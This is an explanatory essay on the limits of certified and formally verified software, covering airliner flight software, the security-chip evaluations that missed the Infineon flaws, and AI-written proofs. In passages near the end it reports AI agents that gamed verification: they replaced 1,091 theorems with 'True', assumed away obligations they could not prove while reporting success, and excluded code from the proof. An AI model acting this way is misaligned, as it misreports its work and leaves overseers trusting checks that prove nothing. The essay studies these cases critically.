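Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes several of these defences. Most airliners use memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, but it doesn't protect data inside the processor. The main defence is voting among several computers, as on the Shuttle. Software can add another, as it did in the landing gear of the Airbus A380, which Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, worked on. The program kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed. If one copy changed, the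 program restored it from the other two.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a new function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software kept too few copies of critical data, but calls this a guess. In a BBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, Airbus describes the fix in general terms, saying that the software rapidly refreshes the corrupted value so that it has no time to affect the controls.

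EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November 2025, the day of the announcement. Airlines had to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. For most aircraft this meant reinstalling the previous software, L103+, and for others it meant replacing the computer. The FAA issued a matching order the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US-registered aircraft, but the agency estimated that only about 550 might need the work, at three hours each.

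Around 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the repair. The repair was fast because an earlier version with a long service record was available and the aircraft could stay on the ground until technicians had installed it.

It is still uncertain whether radiation caused the upset. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC), gives a particle strike as the most likely cause. Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, disputes that there was a solar flare at the time. Both could be right, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive constantly and can also flip bits. Matthew Owens, a space physicist quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, cautioned that nobody knew whether a flipped bit was responsible.

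Later official findings have not settled the question. The NTSB's preliminary report, released in January 2026, lists the design of the ELAC software only as a possible contributing factor, and Daniels noted in May that the investigation was continuing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, uses similar wording and does not mention radiation. It keeps the ban on the affected L104 units but allows airlines to install approved later versions as well as L103+. EASA says it is concerned that, in the worst case, an elevator could move violently enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

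The JetBlue upset was much milder than a catastrophic failure, so it does not show that such failures happen more often than the limit allows. Even a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 55 years to fly a billion hours. If upsets like JetBlue's happened only once in a billion hours, that fleet would have less than a 2% chance of experiencing one in a year. The real rate was therefore probably higher, and it took passenger flights to reveal the problem. A simulator could have exposed the weakness only if its designers had made it flip the right bit at the right moment.

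### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAXs, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, the software followed its specification and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the aircraft handle differently when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS responded as designed. If the pilots corrected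 the tail with their trim switches, MCAS tilted it again five seconds later.

Boeing decided to rely on one sensor because of its hazard assessment. It had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore did not apply. During development, Boeing also changed MCAS so that one activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, but kept the classification.

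In September 2019 the NTSB criticised how Boeing had checked its assumption about the pilots. In the simulator, Boeing had tested an unwanted activation but not the sensor failure that would cause one. The sensor failure also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to diagnose MCAS while dealing with those alarms. A more realistic simulation might have shown that the failure belonged in a higher category.

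As in the Warsaw accident, tests or proofs of the code against its requirements would not have revealed this error. In Rushby's terms, the software was correct but not perfect. These crashes therefore break the good record of certified software only if defects in the requirements count as faults, as they should if the purpose is to protect passengers.

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again 20 months later. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and it can now move the tail only as far as the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

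The FAA is still making such judgements about the 737. CBS News reported in *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* that in September 2026 the agency was investigating a glitch that could disengage an automatic guidance system during an aborted landing. In October, the agency decided that a software problem in the 737 was not hazardous, which cleared the way for it to certify the largest version, the MAX 10, according to Johnsson's *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*.

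## Security chips that passed dozens of evaluations with the same flaw

Security chips are small processors that hold secret keys in identity cards, passports, computers and the USB devices people use to log in. Aviation certifiers mostly worry about faults that ordinary events might trigger, but these chips must also withstand people who are looking for their weaknesses, so a laboratory attacks them before a government agency certifies them. Two flaws in chips from the German company Infineon, published in 2017 and 2024, went undetected in many such evaluations.

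### How Common Criteria works

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products, in use since about 2000. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The vendor writes a *security target*, which specifies the product and the security requirements it claims to meet. Most vendors start from a standard template for that type of product.
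2. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to check the product against the security target.
3. A national agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The vendor chooses one of seven *evaluation assurance levels*, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. Higher levels require more evidence about the design, testing and development process. The highest also require formal verification of the specification, but not of the code that implements it.

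Many Infineon chips have EAL 6 certificates from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). For one such chip, BSI (2025) reports that the laboratory repeated the developer's tests, added its own, and covered all the security functions. The laboratory then tried to break in, and no attack within the reach of a highly capable attacker succeeded, provided customers follow the developer's security instructions. The certificate applies only to the exact version tested, and BSI gives no warranty.

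### The 2017 flaw: predictable primes

A chip makes an RSA encryption key by picking two large prime numbers, p and q, which it keeps secret, and publishing their product, N = pq. The key is safe as long as nobody can work out p and q from N, so the chip must choose them unpredictably. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that Infineon's software library did not choose its primes unpredictably. The flaw became known as ROCA, after the paper's title.

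The library looked for primes of the form

p = kM + (65537^a mod M),

where k and a are random and M is the product of the smallest primes, the first 126 of them for a 2048-bit key. No number of this form is divisible by any of those small primes, so the chip needs fewer attempts to find a prime. But the formula leaves out almost all the primes the chip could have used. Take M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Primes above 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12. With the real M, the fraction is minute.

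The formula also leaves a pattern in the public key. Multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537, so N leaves one of the same few remainders. Anyone who knows the pattern can recognise a weak key in microseconds. Nemec and colleagues estimated that finding the primes behind a 2048-bit key would take up to 100 years on one processor core. The average would be half that, or about 18 days on a thousand cores. For a 1024-bit key, one core would need less than three months.

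The keys worked normally and the numbers were prime, so the chip would have passed tests of whether it could encrypt and sign. The fault was in how the library chose the primes. An evaluator could have found it by studying the method or analysing many keys.

The flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Janovsky and colleagues built a tool that automatically links 16 Common Criteria certificates to the flaw, and found another 119 that refer to those 16. Some of these references may be incidental, but many exist because one certified product contains another, as a smart card contains a chip.

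### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to vote online, sign contracts and access almost all public services. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a population of 1.3 million, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), a statement from the country's Information System Authority (RIA).

Estonia learned of the flaw from the Czech researchers around the end of August 2017, weeks before local elections with online voting. An Austrian company had sent a notice to EU governments in June, but it named only two card products from another supplier and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues found that even their automated map of certificates would not have linked that chip to the products in the notice unless an expert had realised that they shared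 the library. Estonia's former president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, claimed that Infineon had known since February and that neither it nor the card manufacturer had told Estonia, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*.

The government could not replace 800,000 cards quickly, but it could update their software remotely. It had already done so that year to replace outdated certificates, the electronic credentials that tie a key to a person. Engineers wrote an update that switched the cards from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography, which did not use the faulty method of choosing primes. According to Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, this solution was quick to devise, mainly because there were few alternatives, and most of the time went into developing and testing it.

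On 3 November Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards until their owners updated them. ERR News' *RIA* reported that the update system could handle only about 1,000 people at a time, and the authority's director admitted that the system was not perfect. Cardholders had updated about 330,000 cards by 8 December and had until the end of March 2018 to update the rest.

RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* lists ten other countries that had used the chips in identity documents. It presents Estonia as unusual because cardholders could renew their certificates from home and the government could suspend certificates, while other countries had to revoke them. Estonia's digital signatures also carried time stamps, so people could still prove that they had signed a document before the weakness became public.

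### The 2024 flaw: a calculation with a telltale running time

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a different flaw in Infineon's library. It affected the library's code for ECDSA, a way of signing data with elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number and calculates its *modular inverse*. Modulo 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

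The usual way to find an inverse is Euclid's algorithm, which takes a different number of divisions for different numbers. Modulo 101, it needs two divisions for 50 but seven for 62. Someone who can measure how long the calculation takes therefore learns a little about the secret number, and can eventually work out the signing key. An attack that uses physical traces of a calculation instead of its result is called a *side-channel attack*. The standard defences are to make the calculation always take the same time, or to disguise the secret number first.

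Roche detected the timing differences in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker would need the device itself, expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. A successful attacker could make a working copy of a login key such as the YubiKey 5. Kondziela (2025) calls the leak subtle and long-standing in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, an account of another team's work on reproducing the attack.

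NinjaLab reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed through 14 years and about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. The leak may have been subtle, but this type of weakness had been known since Paul Kocher described timing attacks in 1996. In 2019, two research teams published TPM-Fail and Minerva, timing attacks on ECDSA that worked on certified chips from other manufacturers. In the Minerva case, a certified library offered secure and fast versions of its elliptic-curve functions, and the certified smart card built on it had probably used the fast ones by mistake.

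### Why 80 evaluations can be worth little more than one

Suppose that a library has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that one evaluation has a 50% chance of finding it. If the library passes, the chance that it is flawed falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%.

If the evaluations were independent, each further pass would roughly halve this figure, and 80 passes would reduce it to about one in 10^25.

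Now suppose that all the laboratories use similar methods, and that there is a 40% chance that these methods cannot detect the flaw at all. If they can detect it, each evaluation finds it with probability 5/6. A single evaluation still has a 0.6 × 5/6 = 50% chance of success. But the chance that n evaluations all miss the flaw is now

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)^n,

which never falls below 40%, however large n becomes.

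| Evaluations passed | Chance of a flaw, if independent | Chance of a flaw, with shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 80 | about 1 in 10^25 | 4.3% |

The numbers are made up, but any blind spot that the evaluations share will have this effect. Separately written programs that fail on the same hard inputs have the same problem.

The 80 real evaluations were probably far from independent. If they had been, the rule of three would imply that each had less than a 4% chance of finding the flaw. A chance that low is possible for a subtle leak, but evaluations would probably miss the same things for several reasons.

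Most obviously, the evaluations examined the same code and partly relied on one another's results. For example, TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated the M7892, a chip that offered the RSA library from the 2017 case, for BSI's certificates in both 2020 and 2024. The 2020 evaluation re-used results from 2018, although the laboratory repeated a variety of penetration tests (BSI, 2020). The 2024 evaluation re-used results from 2020 (BSI, 2024).

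Laboratories also work from common guidance. The 2025 report lists many shared documents on how to evaluate chips and rate attacks. They help make certificates from different laboratories comparable, but every laboratory may miss an attack that the guidance omits.

Secrecy keeps out people who might have looked at the chips differently. Janovsky and colleagues point out that the laboratories' procedures, tools and results are often confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the work, and that the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a chip. In 2021 a team studying Google's Titan security key worked around this secrecy by using public certification reports to identify smart cards that had similar chips but were easier to experiment on.

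Janovsky and colleagues also object that vendors pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. National agencies limit this danger by supervising the evaluations and accrediting the laboratories. No public evidence suggests that a laboratory knew about either Infineon flaw and kept quiet. Payment could still matter, because a laboratory on a fixed budget has little reason to spend months on an attack nobody asked it to try.

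The evaluations still achieve something, but the public hears only about the flaws that laboratories miss, not those that vendors correct before certification. Janovsky and colleagues compared certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities and found that products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28), though the level had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities. The comparison is weak evidence about chips like Infineon's because it leaves out smart cards, for which the database contains too few reports.

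### Repairs and replies

Estonia's cards could receive new software without relying on the faulty part, but Yubico had deliberately made the firmware on its YubiKeys impossible to change so that an attacker could not install a malicious version. Newer YubiKeys use Yubico's own cryptographic library and do not have the flaw, but owners of older ones could get rid of it only by buying a new key. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that Yubico considered the risk low and promised to decide on exchanges case by case, but that individual customers said it had refused to exchange their keys.

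BSI told heise online that the flaw did not affect German identity cards, passports or residence permits, because none combined Infineon's chips with Infineon's cryptographic library. It issued three new certificates for Infineon chips that run corrected software and protect keys inside computers. It was still analysing other products, and said some could receive updates while others might need "risk management". It left manufacturers to inform their own customers.

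BSI answers more generally in its certification reports that a certificate confirms a product's security as of the date of issue, and that vendors should have the product reassessed regularly because attacks improve. This is a reasonable warning about new kinds of attack, but it is a weaker defence here because timing leaks were well known throughout the 14 years and the 2017 attack built on a mathematical method from 1996. In the 2025 report, BSI added that it may revoke a certificate, especially if an exploitable vulnerability becomes known. The corresponding passages of its 2020 and 2024 reports do not include this.

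European certification is moving to a common EU scheme, the EUCC, which is still based on Common Criteria. In August 2025 the European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) proposed updates to several technical documents, including the one on rating attacks against smart cards. The Commission adopted the amendment on 8 December. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the amendment also covers the certification of product series and how certificates stay valid as products change.

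Better guidance should help every laboratory find the attacks it describes, but it does not make their evaluations more independent. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, which would let people with other methods build on the laboratories' work. Under the EUCC, normally only national authorities can issue certificates at the level "high", but vendors still apply for them. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) certifies another Infineon chip at that level, and TÜV Informationstechnik again did the evaluation.

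## Programs proved correct, and the bugs found around the proofs

The laboratories that evaluated Infineon's chips could look only for attacks they had thought of. A formal proof covers every input its specification allows, including those nobody has thought of. This coverage is the best argument against the view that all software has bugs and nobody can do much about it.

Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, recounts the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that a proof rules out a whole category of bug permanently, instead of one bug at a time. One category is the *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Attackers have exploited these faults for decades, and testers find them one by one. A proof that a program never writes outside its blocks rules out all of them for as long as the code stays the same.

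Two projects produced proofs for programs that people use, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel. Before then, sceptics used to say that proofs worked only for toy programs.

### The CompCert compiler

A fault in a compiler can make a correct program misbehave, and its programmers may search their own code without finding the cause. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, therefore wrote a C compiler and proved that it translates correctly. They used Rocq (then called Coq), a *proof assistant*, which is a program for writing proofs and checking every step.

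Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, set out the theorem formally. In simplified form, for every C program p and every assembly program a,

compile(p) = OK(a) ⟹ every observable behaviour of a is a permitted behaviour of p.

Assembly is a readable form of machine instructions. A program's observable behaviour is what it reads and writes and whether it stops. If the source program p can only print 7, then the compiled assembly a must also print 7, though it may calculate it in fewer steps.

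CompCert's correctness theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. The theorem guarantees nothing after the C program does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert also doesn't fix bugs in the programs it compiles.

CompCert compiles a program in a series of passes, each of which either improves the program or rewrites it in a slightly lower-level language. Leroy's team proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, then combined the proofs to cover the whole series. One pass decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, its few fastest storage places. An unproved program makes this choice, then a proved program checks the result and stops the compilation if the check fails.

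CompCert's theorem covers the steps after the C text has been parsed into a tree and before the assembly code is printed. Parsing, printing, assembling and linking are therefore part of the trusted base, as are the formal definitions of C and assembly, Rocq's proof checker, and the software that turns the proved code into a working program.

The first version took about three person-years of work, spread over five years, and came to 42,000 lines of Rocq. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

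### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. A fault in the kernel can defeat every protection built on top of it. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, which describes a proof for 8,700 lines of C.

They first wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. They then proved that a more detailed design allows only behaviour that the specification allows, and that the C code allows only behaviour that the design allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the C code can therefore never overflow a buffer, crash or get stuck in an endless loop.

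The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the kernel's startup code and about 600 lines of assembly were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled machine code for some processors, so for those it no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct.

Klein's team reported that testing found 16 defects in the C code before the proof began in earnest, and that the proof exposed another 144. But Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pre-QED* that the kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At the same rate of work per line of code, verifying the Space Shuttle's 420,000 lines would have taken nearly 1,000 person-years.

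### Random programs against eleven compilers

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah compared CompCert with ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They used Csmith, a tool they had built to generate random C programs. These programs avoid operations that C leaves undefined, so all correct compilers should produce the same result. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

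"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every mainstream compiler tested, including GCC and LLVM, silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. In CompCert, the tests found such errors only in parts that its proof did not cover. After CompCert's developers corrected these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code.

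Csmith also exposed a mistake in the trusted base. For one processor, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal definition of the processor set no limit on that number, so the proof was valid for that definition but not for the real processor. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm in this case.

Csmith could test only a sample of possible programs, but the same sampling had found bugs in every other compiler it tested. CompCert optimizes programs less than GCC does, so it has fewer places for mistakes. That may explain why it had fewer bugs, but it hardly explains why all the wrong code came from the unproved parts.

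### A compression library written and proved by AI

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. They used Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, presents lean-zip as evidence that a general-purpose AI can now produce proved software.

One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing any sequence of bytes shorter than one gigabyte (2^30 bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original. The number of such sequences has about 2.6 billion digits.

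This theorem alone does not require lean-zip to make anything smaller, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also does not cover decompressing a file that another program or an attacker made. The agents proved other properties, including some about the compression format.

Kiran Gopinathan then had a Claude agent look for faults by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. Gopinathan describes the experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on learning that the code was proved correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the code 105,823,818 times.

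The fuzzers found no memory fault in the proved code. By the rule of three, this is evidence that the fault rate is below one in 35 million runs, but only for inputs like those the fuzzers generated. The result is partly due to Lean itself, which prevents most memory faults even in code with no theorems about it.

The fuzzers did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. A ZIP file records how much data it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size, as the ordinary unzip program does. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash. A fault like this, which lets an attacker make a program unusable, is called a *denial of service*.

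The other bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests n bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. A 64-bit number can be no larger than 2^64 − 1, and anything bigger wraps round to start again from zero. If a file makes the program request 2^64 − 1 bytes, the total is

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23.

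The runtime therefore allocates about 23 bytes, but the program reads the file into them as if they could hold 2^64 − 1. When Gopinathan wrote, the bug affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval.

A theorem about the archive reader could have caught the first bug. More theorems about lean-zip would not have caught the second, because they would all have assumed that the runtime worked.

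### Valid proofs that missed the point

A proof can also be valid and rest on a sound trusted base, yet leave out what matters. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes several cases from a collection of security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for verification. SPARK's proof tool breaks the claims about a program into small statements called *proof obligations*. The tool proved all 49,280 obligations for this collection, but the code still contained faults.

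One bug was in the agents' code for FrodoKEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. FrodoKEM packs the bits of a message into a grid of 64 numbers. The smallest version puts two bits in each number, and the larger versions put in three or four. The agents' code always used two, so it was right only for the smallest version.

Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. More exactly, the agents had proved only that the FrodoKEM code was free of run-time errors such as overflows, and no proof obligation described what the packing should produce. *Known-answer tests*, which compare a program's output with published correct results, exposed the mistake in the larger versions but passed for the smallest.

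In another case the agents swapped two fields when calculating keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. When Philipp tried the code with OpenSSH, an independent program, the two sides appeared to connect, but the first encrypted message failed. Again, no proof obligation covered the order of the fields.

Proofs about what a program computes also don't cover how long it takes to run, so they would not have revealed the timing leak in Infineon's chips. Philipp used separate tools to look for such leaks.

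### The dispute over what a proof can establish

Long before any of these projects, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that verification could not give people the confidence that mathematics does. Mathematicians often publish faulty proofs. They come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it, teach it and use the result, and someone usually notices if it is wrong. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs would never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. They also expected the specification of a real program to be long, complicated and constantly changing.

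"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for mathematicians to check as they check each other's theorems. Dijkstra called the paper "a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". The better reply is that a machine can check such proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, tells users that they need to trust only its *kernel*, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs. Several people have written independent kernels, and if two of them disagree, at least one has a fault. Such faults do occur, but a few thousand lines of checker are easier to examine than millions of lines of proof.

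De Millo and his colleagues were closer to right about specifications. A checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but someone still has to read the statement. Wang and colleagues had AI agents translate CompCert from Rocq into Lean, and the first audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". Lean accepted these because "True" is a valid statement and very easy to prove. The audit caught the substitutions by comparing the translation with the original.

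The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). People can prove things about a program as a mathematical object, but a running program is a process in a physical machine, and only observation can show how a machine behaves. The rules of arithmetic are enough to prove that adding 1 to 6 gives 7, but not that a particular chip will store a 7. Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee the performance of a running program, even in theory.

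Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, protested to the journal that Fetzer had misrepresented their field. Many researchers accepted his distinction but denied that it undermined program verification. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the British microprocessor Viper, wrote in 1989 that a proof can be about a model of a device but never about the device itself. Bridge builders accept the same limit when their calculations assume that the steel is as strong as the supplier claims.

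Fetzer's logic is sound and rules out any absolute guarantee for a physical machine. But it applies equally to everything engineers build, so it gives no reason to think proofs have little value. Their value depends on how much the trusted base includes and how often it fails. Extending seL4's proof to machine code made its trusted base smaller, and the overflow in Lean's runtime is an example of how code that is still trusted can fail.

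Some projects leave the link between proof and product partly unproved. Amazon proves properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for access rules, but customers use separate code written in Rust. De Moura reports that Amazon runs about 100 million random tests each night to check that the two agree. Anthropic's FlashProve produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. It exists as a research paper, a Lean protocol and working code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers will not promise that all three match.

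### The push to verify ordinary software

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models suit this work unusually well because the checker rejects any invalid proof they make up, and they can try again. For the same reason, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) points out that using AI agents to write proofs adds nothing to the trusted base.

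The 2026 results support the prediction about cost. One expert directing AI agents moved CompCert's proved core, almost 150,000 lines of Rocq, to Lean in about six weeks, though the agents had the original proofs to follow. For FrodoKEM, Philipp spent about six hours supervising agents on work that would have taken a junior developer six weeks. In November, Google DeepMind proved that a compiled version of the encryption library in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The proof about the machine instructions alone took 5.3 million lines of Lean, and the agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

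Investors are backing start-ups that work on software verification. *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Axiom raised $200 million in March, and Inc. Russia reports that &Truth has raised $70 million. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, told Cade Metz of the New York Times that the methods behind AI's recent successes in mathematics can also verify software. The verification company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that proofs could end the race to patch each new vulnerability.

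The broadest effort so far is OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

The libraries had no formal specifications, so the team used their *fuzz harnesses*, short programs that pass a fuzzer's generated bytes to a library. Software turned each harness into a theorem that the harness does not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, or repaired the library if it found a bug. The work exposed hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer would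 be unlikely to reach such a case.

### Who writes the specification

A proof about a fuzz harness covers only the ways that harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. Suppose there are 64 bytes and a program reads 40, then another 40. The second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof that the harness never crashes is valid even though the library still has the bug.

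Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the real libraries and found that the harnesses used an average of 22.1% of the available functions. They had AI agents write broader harnesses that call the functions in any permitted order. These used 89.3%, and ordinary fuzzing with them revealed new bugs. But nobody has proved the broader theorems, which are much harder because a program can make any number of calls and each may depend on earlier ones. Anthropic cautions that verified software can still have bugs, and that each guarantee covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions.

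Writing better specifications by hand is slow. Volunteers and companies have been adding *contracts*, statements of what each function requires and guarantees, to the standard library of the Rust language. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* says that growth stalled around October 2025, with only a small fraction of the library covered. The project turned to a tool that generates harnesses automatically.

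AI models are still much better at proving a specification than at writing one. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real programming problems. About a quarter of its solutions that passed every test were still wrong on some input. With a correct formal specification, the share of problems it solved rose from 85% to 95%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the rest described only part of the required behaviour.

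Anthropic found a similar gap when it tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 21 known bugs. The model had to argue informally that the code obeyed its rules and report any bug it found. It found all 21 when the researchers gave it the rule the code broke, but eight when it had to work out the rule for itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

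An agent that writes both the code and the specification can also make a failing proof succeed by changing what has to be proved. One of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, so it inserted instructions to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began to exclude pieces of code from the proof instead. A simple automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

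June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI may create a false sense of security. Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, said that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

Even a careful specification can repeat the programmer's misunderstanding. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) used a model checker on a working restaurant's card-payment software and found seven gaps in how it handled failures. The model checker could not detect one further fault, because the code and the simulated payment service used in the audit both used the wrong format for the real service's replies. One request to the payment company's own test service showed that a whole set of recovery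 steps could never run.

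## When the program that checks proofs has a bug

The proofs about CompCert, seL4 and lean-zip are too long for anyone to check reliably by hand, so people rely on programs called proof checkers. A proof checker can have a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets it accept something false. In 2026, researchers using AI models found several soundness bugs in widely used checkers.

### How a small kernel checks a large proof

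Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. It takes some work to find two factors of 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, however the factors were found. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq rely on this difference. A person or an AI model builds a proof with large, complicated tools that search for the missing steps. The tools write out the complete proof in a simple language, and the proof assistant's small kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If a tool makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

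The small kernel goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s. Lawrence Paulson explains in *50 years of proof assistants* that LCF's programming language prevented any code outside the kernel from producing a theorem. LCF did not need to keep whole proofs, but Lean and Rocq keep them so that a second program can recheck them.

A soundness bug in one subject can be used to prove false statements in any other. Suppose a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, and let Q be any statement, such as "this autopilot never divides by zero". The proof of 0 = 1 also proves "0 = 1 or Q", because an "or" needs only one true side. But ordinary arithmetic proves that 0 ≠ 1, which rules out the first side and leaves Q. The same steps would prove the opposite of Q. Logicians call this the *principle of explosion*.

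Proofs that don't use the bug remain valid, and their owners can run them again through a corrected kernel.

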